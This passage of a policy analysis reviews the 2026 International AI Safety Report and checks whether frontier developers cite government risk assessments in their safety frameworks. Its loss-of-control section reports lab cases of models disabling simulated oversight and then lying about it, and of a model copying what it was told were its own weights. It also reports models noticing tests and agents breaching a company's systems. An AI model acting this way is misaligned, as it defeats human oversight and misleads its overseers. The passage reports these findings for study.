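The 2026 edition has separate chapters on what general-purpose AI can do and how that may change, what emerging risks it poses, and how well the available methods manage those risks.

On the first, Bengio and colleagues describe strong but uneven abilities. Models answered expert-level science questions yet lost track of long tasks. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models had also come to recognise more often that they were being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

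The report's second key update is the more specific source for some figures on safeguards and open-weight models. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. They also put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer building a threat model therefore can't assume that refusals will stop a patient attacker, and an ability it withholds may soon be available from someone else.

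The chapter on risks is the most likely to serve as a baseline. Each of its sections has a part on evidence gaps, which shows where the authors think their findings are weak. They consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

#### Biological and chemical misuse

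The evidence that models have relevant scientific knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that they make an attack easier. In one study, OpenAI's model o3 troubleshot virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models can supply some tacit knowledge, which the UK government's 2023 annex had listed among the remaining barriers to making weapons.

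The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence on real-world uplift as mixed. Early studies found little or no effect, generally too small to be statistically significant, but they used few participants and models that soon became outdated. A later study by Anthropic found that a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. The report calls for larger studies to confirm such results.

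Researchers in such studies use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because an experiment on weapons development could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Companies also withhold some results because they are sensitive. Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones, so a developer has a weaker basis for a chemical threat model.

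The report covers some specialised biological tools that the UK discussion paper left out, because its definition of general-purpose AI includes models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. One study rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

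The International AI Safety Report leaves open which attackers would gain most from AI. Some experts expect AI mainly to make skilled attackers more efficient, while others worry more about novices. Experts also disagree about how much the difficulty of getting equipment and materials still holds people back.

#### Cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues report "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. They are much less sure that AI has made attacks more frequent or severe, because better detection could also explain a rise in reported attacks.

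A table in the cyber section lists this judgement separately for different kinds of attack. AI "very likely" contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes. For stolen data and passwords, its contribution appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes. These distinctions help a developer decide which attacks to test for first, though the table doesn't give percentages for terms such as "very likely".

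Performance figures need more care. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" in one competition. The main text explains that the 77% refers only to flaws the organisers had planted, and that the system also found some unintended ones. Finding 77% of the planted flaws in real programs is impressive, but it is not the same as finding 77% of all their flaws. A developer should take the figure from the main text.

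Results also varied with the difficulty of the contest. One system finished in the top 3% of a competition designed for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making the critical decisions. At the time, nobody had reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. That statement predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

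#### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They say a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The UK discussion paper had separated ability from tendency. Adding the setting gives developers something else to examine, such as whether a model can spend money, run code or access a power grid.

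The evidence came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another test, a model copied files to a new server after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights. But models failed at practical steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control. It noted that some experts find even human extinction plausible while others reject the idea, and it took neither side.

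The Hugging Face breach led to a more worried assessment. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a September 2026 brief in which the panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what people intended, had come together with the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

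The two bodies define loss of control differently, though. For the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An incident that people eventually stopped might meet this definition but not the report's stricter one. A developer that adopts "loss of control" as a risk category should say which definition it uses, because a test based on one could miss cases that meet only the other. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Because Bengio leads both bodies, their conclusions aren't wholly independent.

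### What a developer can and cannot take from it

A synthesis is most useful to a developer as a summary of the evidence that the developer didn't write. If a company claims that its model poses little biological risk because earlier uplift studies found no effect, it would have to explain why it discounts the later study and the authors' criticisms of the earlier ones. A reviewer doesn't need to be a biologist to check whether it has.

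The International AI Safety Report also gives developers common terms. The 2026 edition lists seven abilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and evading oversight, and defines each by a system's observable behavior. Two companies that used these definitions could compare results without first agreeing on whether a machine can intend to deceive. The report sets out known disagreements as well, so that a developer can say which side it has taken and why.

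Some of the report's material comes closer to a threat model. One diagram traces the "cyberattack chain" from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Another, adapted from outside research, divides biological weapons development into tasks and marks where general-purpose models or specialised tools could help. A developer could design a test for each marked task, but would still need to specify the attacker and estimate the harm.

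The International AI Safety Report sets no capability thresholds of its own. Its biology section describes the levels at which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add safeguards, but those thresholds were set by the companies, not by a government. On loss of control, the report says it is hard to tell what level of capability should make safeguards mandatory, and it lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

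The International AI Safety Report also does not rank threat scenarios by likelihood or severity. Its four scenarios for 2030, which come from the OECD, describe how fast AI might progress, from stagnation to acceleration. A company with money for only one thorough study would have to decide for itself whether to study biology or hacking.

The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no recommendations. The 2024 rules required it to be neutral on policy, and it has remained neutral since. A developer can't truthfully claim that the report advised it to release a model or hold one back.

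This limits how anyone could have used the report so far. Members of the advisory panel are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, and the Australian government has published a summary of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month. These are all background uses, and it is much harder to find firm evidence that a regulator based a rule on the report or that a developer built a threat model from it.

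### Criticisms and replies

In a multi-author paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time but criticised how governments had set it up, citing its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and soon-to-expire mandate. The concern about the mandate soon eased, as the UK agreed to provide the secretariat until the report finds a long-term international home and Bengio stayed on as chair.

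The 2026 edition narrowed the report's scope further rather than widening it. Bengio's reasons, given in the foreword, are that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN panel. A developer concerned with weapons or hacking loses little from this, but one whose product could cause large-scale discrimination now needs a second baseline. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 edition, including groups from Africa, India and Türkiye, but reviewers don't decide what goes in.

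Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made the more basic objection that the first full report listed risks without considering whether the list was complete or explaining how its authors had chosen them. He also thought the report concentrated too much on technical fixes. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisations that employ them. On this view, testing a model by itself cannot show that it is safe.

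The 2026 edition addresses part of this objection, though not in direct reply to Dobbe, whom it lists as an informal reviewer. Bengio and colleagues explain their choice of risks by citing the summit's declaration, which singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity. They also discuss the settings in which people deploy AI and how society could withstand failures. The foreword mentions "extensive consultation" about the narrower scope, but not which risks the authors considered and rejected. A developer that uses the list should therefore treat it as a starting point and look for omissions.

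Dobbe's argument about systems looks stronger after the Hugging Face breach. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and was also concerned that training methods can give agents goals of their own. One of its members called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. A developer that uses the International AI Safety Report only as a list of dangerous abilities to test its model for would miss such cybersecurity failures.

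The most important criticism of the report as a baseline is that it doesn't form a scientific consensus. Bommasani (2025), a contributor, argues this in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, though he also calls the first full report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He contrasts it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Bengio named as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument. Where they can't, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and publish dissenting comments. The AI report identifies existing agreement, and its authors choose sources by their own judgement of quality, without requiring peer review.

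The UK government's 2024 rules had already addressed the point about peer review. They let authors use other high-quality work if they acknowledged its limits, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review. Bommasani himself largely answers the point about consensus. The report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months, and he thinks another body should work on reaching agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, was meant only to help the world "move towards greater consensus".

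A developer can cite the report for what its authors concluded from the evidence, but should check that a passage describes agreement before citing it to show that "scientists agree". The passages on biological uplift and loss of control mostly describe disagreement.

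## Finding out whether developers cite these documents

A developer that uses a government assessment as its baseline has to cite it somewhere for outsiders to see where the company departs from it. A text search for citations is therefore a fair first test. A search of the 2026 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta found no citation of the UK papers, the International AI Safety Report, the Homeland Security report or NIST AI 800-1, though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do mention contact with governments. The search did not cover system cards or the frameworks of eight other developers, so it is much weaker evidence about the industry than about these four large companies' policies.

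### How to run the search

The first step is to list the developers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Six more had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. These eight are the first to check for additions to the list.

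The next step is to get the current version of the policy, preferably from the developer's own website. METR's December 2025 comparison, which earlier sections used, quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the first version of Meta's. All three companies have since replaced those versions. METR's November 2026 index lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as its newest. Meta announced its second version on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

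These revisions change the threat models. Meta's second version replaced the scenario about small groups and laboratory protocols with one in which such groups increase the impact of an otherwise minor attack, and added loss of control as a third risk area. A reader who compared Meta's old scenarios with a government document would be checking a policy that Meta no longer follows.

A company can also have two frameworks in force at once, and a search of one would miss a citation that appears only in the other. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI applied the older framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities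 in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law.

System cards go by several names. Meta calls its own "preparedness reports", though the one for its model Muse Spark 1.1 is titled an evaluation report. Anthropic publishes system cards and, every three to six months, Risk Reports. These are probably the best place to look for a baseline, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to giving in each one its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

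With the texts in hand, the reader searches for titles, issuing bodies and abbreviations:

- **UK papers:** "frontier AI", "Government Office for Science", "gov.uk"
- **International AI Safety Report:** the title, "International Scientific Report" (its earlier name), "Bengio"
- **Homeland Security report:** "Homeland Security", "DHS", "Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction"
- **NIST AI 800-1:** "800-1", "Managing Misuse Risk", "NIST", "CAISI", "AI Safety Institute"
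- **Contact with officials:** "government", "officials", "agencies", "AI Security Institute"

The search should include web addresses because a developer may link to a document without naming it. The only UK government page that Google DeepMind cites appears as a bare web address in a footnote, so a search for titles would miss it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the term "model-independent" for evidence that does not come from testing the model. A government assessment would fit that description, so the search should include this term too.

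Finally, the reader opens each hit and sorts it by the four uses: background, consultation, adopted scenario or adopted threshold. Some hits will fit none of these, such as a mention of a law or of a different document from the same agency. The reader should record the passage, version and date for each entry, and mark any text left out of the search as "unchecked" rather than "no citation".

### What the search found

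The frameworks in question are Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer and text searched | Cites any of the four? | Closest passage | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026, whole text | No | Risk Reports will document the "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" to assess | None shown |
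| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026, whole text | No | Takes feedback, "where appropriate", from "the U.S. government, the European Commission and other government agencies" | Consultation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026, as far as section 5.2 | No | Footnote link to a UK government page on safety processes; "may engage" governments | Background, from a different document; possible consultation |
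| Meta, version 2, April 2026, as far as section 4.2.2 | No | Threat modelling draws on "engagements with governments" | Consultation |
| Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic | Unchecked | None | Unknown |

Other texts that remain unchecked include every system card and Risk Report, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's compliance framework, the July 2026 evaluation report from Meta (2026), and anything a newcomer has published since December 2025. METR's comparison quotes from all eight frameworks in the last row, but selected quotations cannot show that the rest of a document lacks a citation.

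The most important gap is the system cards. A developer could reasonably keep its framework short and discuss outside evidence in the report on a particular model, so developers could still cite these documents regularly elsewhere despite the four "No" entries.

Google DeepMind's footnote comes closest to a citation. It links to the UK government's page *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, along with pages from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The links all accompany a remark that Google DeepMind's framework draws on the wider discussion of such frameworks. Counting the footnote as use of the UK discussion paper would be a mistake, because that paper is about what the risks are and the linked UK page is about how developers should manage them.

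OpenAI also names a related document, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, as an influence, together with ISO 42001, an international standard on managing AI. The framework and NIST AI 800-1 are separate documents from the same agency. A reader who searched for "NIST" and counted the hits would therefore credit OpenAI with using NIST AI 800-1, which it doesn't mention.

Meta makes the strongest statement about working with governments. Its threat modelling begins with workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and how they could happen. For some kinds of risk, Meta writes, this "will necessarily include working with government officials", who have knowledge the assessment needs. Meta does not name the officials or the risks. It also withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell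 whether the officials' advice changed anything.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use more guarded phrases, such as "where appropriate" and "may engage", which allow for consultation but don't show that any took place. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement but found it still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

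The companies describe what they will tell governments about as specifically as what they will learn from them. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers. Google DeepMind aims to inform authorities if a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Meta will send governments summaries of its assessments of internal use, as appropriate. If officials use such material in their next assessment, some of the baseline will come from the companies themselves.

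### What adoption looks like

The missing citations would mean little if developers never credited outside sources for their thresholds or categories. But they do.

OpenAI's governance framework counts a harm as severe if, among other things, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries. The framework's four risk categories (CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control) are the ones that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always consider (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). OpenAI also repeats some of the Code's wording, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

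OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not manipulation. The governance framework includes manipulation because the Code does. The effect on testing may be small, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. Still, an outside list made the company consider another threat and explain what it was doing about it. OpenAI follows the Code and the Californian statute because they carry legal weight, which the four government documents mostly lack.

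Google DeepMind's use of a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, is closer to the use of a reference baseline. The scheme sets out levels for how well a company protects its model weights against theft. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level for each of its thresholds and explains where it departs from the scheme. It adopts RAND's security goals but not the specific measures RAND lists, and adds its own level, "2+", to deal with insiders and well-funded criminals. It also acknowledges that RAND did not design the scheme for models that might try to steal their own weights, and says it uses the scheme for that case because it lacks a better reference. Anthropic refers to the same levels.

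Google DeepMind had no legal duty to use RAND's security levels, as far as its framework shows. It used them largely because they were specific enough to apply. A company can tell roughly whether its security meets RAND's level 3, but it could not check its model against the UK's 2030 scenario about terrorists in the same way.

### Government testing is separate evidence

A developer may also report that a government body tested its model. Such reports will probably account for most of the hits in a search of system cards for "AI Security Institute" or "CAISI". Developers have good reason to mention this testing, because a named outside tester makes a safety claim more credible. All four companies' frameworks already provide for outside experts or evaluators, and none names a government assessment.

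A government test of a model does not show which threats the developer considered in its own assessment or how it chose them. UK AISI could spend a week trying to get around a model's safeguards and report what it found, even if the developer had never read the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat UK AISI helps to run. A developer could also base its whole biology assessment on NIST's three attacker profiles without giving any official access to the model.

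So any audit needs a separate column for testing. Testing counts as consultation only if the developer reports that officials helped decide what to test for, or that the officials' test results changed a threat model.

### What two wider comparisons add

Two organisations have compared all twelve frameworks in more depth, though neither set out to count citations of government documents.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested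 improvement, so readers who disagree with a score can see which part of the assessment they dispute.

Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
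|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification, where a government assessment would be most useful, has the lowest median score. Stelling and colleagues divide it into classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk turns into harm. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they had settled on categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks and had no process for noticing others. Reading what governments publish would take little effort but would only partly fix this, because the criterion concerns open-ended testing that might reveal dangers nobody has described, which a published report cannot contain.

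Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often using words like "severe" that had no measurable meaning. A government baseline would help less with this weakness, because the four government documents don't give a number for acceptable risk either.

The study also found that several companies judge their own risk partly by comparison with competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Google DeepMind's 2026 version still lets the company conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on them. An outside baseline that stayed fixed between editions would make any decline in standards easier to see.

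These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes. They also acknowledge that they checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. The scores predate the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For instance, most companies in the study scored zero for having a dedicated risk officer, but Meta's current framework names an executive responsible for carrying out risk assessments.

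METR looked for elements that the companies' frameworks share, without scoring the frameworks, and found nine. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven describe how they protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when they test. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Use of outside risk assessments is not among the nine elements, so a framework could contain all of them without mentioning a government assessment.

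METR's comparison also shows that the companies largely agree on the main dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. The exception, Cohere, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Most also cover cyberattacks. The misuse chapter of the UK discussion paper covers the same two subjects, but this overlap alone doesn't show that the companies took them from the paper.

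### How the count can mislead

That inference would be weak, because the overlap has other possible explanations. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI credits METR. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI together in a footnote. The companies have clearly read one another's work, so if two of their frameworks resemble a government paper, the companies may have borrowed from each other rather than from the paper.

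Publication dates can rule out some cases of one document drawing on another. Anthropic's first policy appeared on 19 September 2023, more than a month before the UK discussion paper. Google DeepMind's first version has the same date as the interim International AI Safety Report, 17 May 2024, so neither could have relied on the published text of the other. A reader can also compare the versions of a developer's policy from before and after a government document came out. Anthropic explains each of its revisions since April 2026 in a changelog, and none of the explanations mentions a government assessment. Most concern wording, review procedures or a threshold that had proved hard to apply.

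Advisers are another source of overlap. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also belongs to the consortium that NIST set up around its AI Safety Institute, partners with UK AISI, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. An idea from METR could therefore reach a company's framework and a government's guidance separately, and the company would have no reason to cite the guidance. Several of the companies also have direct contact with the writers of the International AI Safety Report, as reviewers of its drafts.

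A count of citations will also miss some influence. A safety team may read the NIST draft and copy its advice on uplift studies, but not cite the draft in its short public policy. Or an official may describe a threat to a company in a private meeting, as Meta's account of its workshops suggests. The better the government's information, the less likely the company is to be able to publish its source.

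The opposite error is to treat a citation as proof that a developer used the document. If Google DeepMind deleted its footnote, the thresholds in its framework would stay the same. A company that wanted to look diligent could easily add the International AI Safety Report to a similar footnote.

Comparing the content of company policies with government documents avoids some of these problems. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compares Anthropic's first policy with government guidance on adding stronger precautions as models become more capable. This method can show whether a policy meets a government's recommendations, even if the company didn't cite them, but it can't show where the company got its ideas.

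The best evidence of uncredited use is probably a shared detail that two groups would be unlikely to come up with independently. Concern about novices making biological weapons is too common to be evidence. But if a system card rated attackers on the same four attributes as the NIST draft, or tested whether a model made an attack seem more manageable, its developer very likely drew on the draft. Meta's current framework distinguishes states from other attackers, and high-skilled attackers from low-skilled ones, but these distinctions are too common to trace to a particular source.

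### Why developers build their own threat models

None of the four companies explains why it didn't start from a government assessment. They do give reasons for how they choose threats, and some of those reasons would make it hard to adopt a government's scenarios unchanged.

Meta wants threats it can test. It includes a harm in its framework only if the harm meets four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the harm and define at least one scenario on that path that it can simulate.
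- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the harm at that scale or cost, or with that level of skill, using existing tools without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Much of what governments have written would fail at least one of these criteria. The UK's terrorist scenario has no steps to simulate. Labour market disruption, one of the discussion paper's main societal harms, unfolds too gradually, and Meta leaves such harms to other company processes. The criteria are sensible for deciding what to test before a release but less so for judging what is dangerous, because a threat that nobody yet knows how to simulate could still be serious. Meta partly accepts this, since it keeps a list of possible threats that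 need more research and acknowledges that it cannot have anticipated every scenario.

Google DeepMind has evidence that a government lacks about one of its thresholds, which concerns models that speed up AI research. For most threats, the company has to allow for attackers who try harder than its own testers to get the most out of a model. For AI research, it expects no one to try much harder than Google does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. An outside body could set a threshold for AI research but would depend on the company to report whether a model had crossed it.

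Anthropic stresses that its understanding changes quickly, and a yearly report could not have kept up with its recent revisions. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of controls. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, after finding it difficult to define in practice. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

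Anthropic also acknowledges the main objection to its own approach, which is that if each company argues its case in its own way, "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. Anthropic is therefore calling for common judges more than a common list of threats, though the judges would presumably need some list to work from.

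OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal one so that it can use its own definition of catastrophic risk and go beyond what the law requires. It says it has no finished threat model for nuclear weapons because the relevant expertise is classified and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It intends to keep developing threat models and to ask national security specialists how best to assess the risk. Nuclear weapons are the one area where a developer openly says that it cannot do the work with public information, and the Homeland Security report would not provide the missing information.

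None of these reasons would stop a company from adding a page on the published government scenarios it considered and rejected. Meta would have the least work, since it could note which of its four criteria each scenario fails.

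## Establishing what authority a document has

A company that cited these documents would have to describe each one accurately, and "the government found" is usually the wrong description. Governments can commission, fund, publish and promote documents without endorsing their contents. Authority is separate from quality, since a discussion paper can rest on better evidence than an official policy. But a document's authority limits what a developer can claim by citing it, and a government can disown some documents much more easily than others.

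### Grades of standing

| Grade | What the government has committed itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | The content, until it changes the policy | Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models |
| Report ordered by law or executive order | Having the report written | The Homeland Security report |
| Agency guidance | The advice, which is often voluntary | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
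| Draft for comment | Considering whether to give the advice | NIST AI 800-1 |
| Commissioned expert report | Paying for the work and publishing it | The International AI Safety Report |
| Discussion paper | Raising the subject | The UK frontier AI paper |

When a president or legislature orders a report, the order determines who writes it and usually what it must cover, but the president or legislature can ignore all of the report's recommendations.

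The grades are not a strict ranking. A commissioned expert report may well persuade scientists more than agency guidance does, and a document can belong to two grades at once. NIST AI 800-1, for example, contains agency guidance but is a draft. Developers should cite it as a draft, because the agency asked the public to find faults in it and may drop any part of it.

A document's first few pages are the best place to find out what authority it has, because they usually contain a disclaimer and a list of contributors. The reader is looking for who gave final approval to the text. Press releases are less reliable because words like "backed" and "supported" are vague.

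### What the documents disclaim

According to its disclaimer, the UK discussion paper represents neither government policy nor the views of its expert reviewers, "who only provided comments for consideration". A developer would therefore be wrong to cite it as British policy or as the opinion of Bengio, who was one of the eight reviewers. The paper is still good evidence of which dangers British officials thought worth discussing in October 2023, and the government would find it awkward to argue later that those dangers were too far-fetched for a company to consider.

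The UK government also labels each publication on its website, and the label is a quick but unreliable check of its authority. It labels the discussion paper "Research and analysis" and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report "Independent report", which fits their disclaimers. But it also labels the 2024 interim edition "Research and analysis", although Bengio had the final say over that text.

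The *International AI Safety Report* looks more official than it is. The first full edition, from January 2025, has a Crown copyright notice and a number in a British ministry's research series, but its disclaimer states that it "does not represent the views" of any government that supported it. The 2026 edition changes this to "does not necessarily represent", which leaves open that some of those governments agree with it but doesn't identify them.

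Both editions open with forewords by ministers, which are the closest governments come to endorsing the content. In 2025, the British and French ministers called the report "a global reference point and a tool to inform policy on AI safety". The 2026 edition has forewords from Britain and India, and the British minister called it an essential tool for policymakers. A developer could fairly quote these forewords as evidence that governments take the report seriously, but the ministers were recommending it to other policymakers, and none of them adopted a particular finding.

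The Homeland Security report gets its authority from President Biden's order, in which he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study the danger and report back to him. The findings and recommendations are the department's own, so a developer can write that the department reached a conclusion in a report the president ordered, but not that the president reached it. The developer also can't write that the other federal agencies agreed, since the department only consulted them.

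An accurate citation of NIST AI 800-1 would mention that it is voluntary, that it is the second public draft, and that the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it. Naming the institute matters because it has since changed. It became CAISI in 2025, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its name in November 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't affect the draft, which dates from January 2025, but any guidance the center issues now might carry more political weight than the draft did, and perhaps less scientific weight if the White House is involved.

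### What American backing meant

The United States declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out and said American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which had represented the US on the previous edition, did not respond to a request for comment. It is unclear whether officials objected to the content or wanted less to do with such international efforts. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, shortly before the report appeared.

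The report had little American backing to lose. The 2024 interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed the American adviser as "Department of Commerce", where other countries had a named person. The 2025 edition named Saif M. Khan of the same department. No adviser approved the text on behalf of the US, and the disclaimer ruled out treating the report as the view of any government.

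The UK government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* still included a US Commerce Department lawyer, Abby Warren, in July 2025, six months after the change of president. By February 2026, the list had no American entry. Supporting governments appear only in the list of advisers and the forewords, so "signing" the report probably meant little more than agreeing to stay on that list.

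The other countries on the list did not endorse the findings either. The 2026 report's Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback, although an official announcement carried by PR Newswire described the report as "backed by" the panel. Many panel members do not work in government ministries. Australia's representative, for example, was a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency.

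The figure given for the 2026 edition, "over 30 countries and international organisations", includes the EU, the OECD and the UN. A developer that wrote "more than 30 countries endorsed this finding" would be wrong about both the number of countries and the endorsement.

The American decision matters for the Seoul commitments because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies. They could never have presented the report as their government's view, but until 2026 they could have pointed out that their government had sent an adviser. A company that wants to ignore the report now has an easy excuse, though not a very good one, because the evidence on biological uplift is just as strong without an American name on the list.

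Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary, gives the report more authority than this. It calls the 2025 edition authoritative and "carefully crafted to establish scientific and political consensus". That may have been the aim, but the experts wrote in that edition that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", and the disclaimer denies that there was political agreement on the content.

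### Two other designs

Governments can commit themselves to a scientific report much more firmly than this. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. Scientists write its main reports, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording. The authors are there to keep the summary consistent with the underlying chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without negotiating each sentence.

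Governments approved the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but do not approve its text. The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members (Desmarais, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

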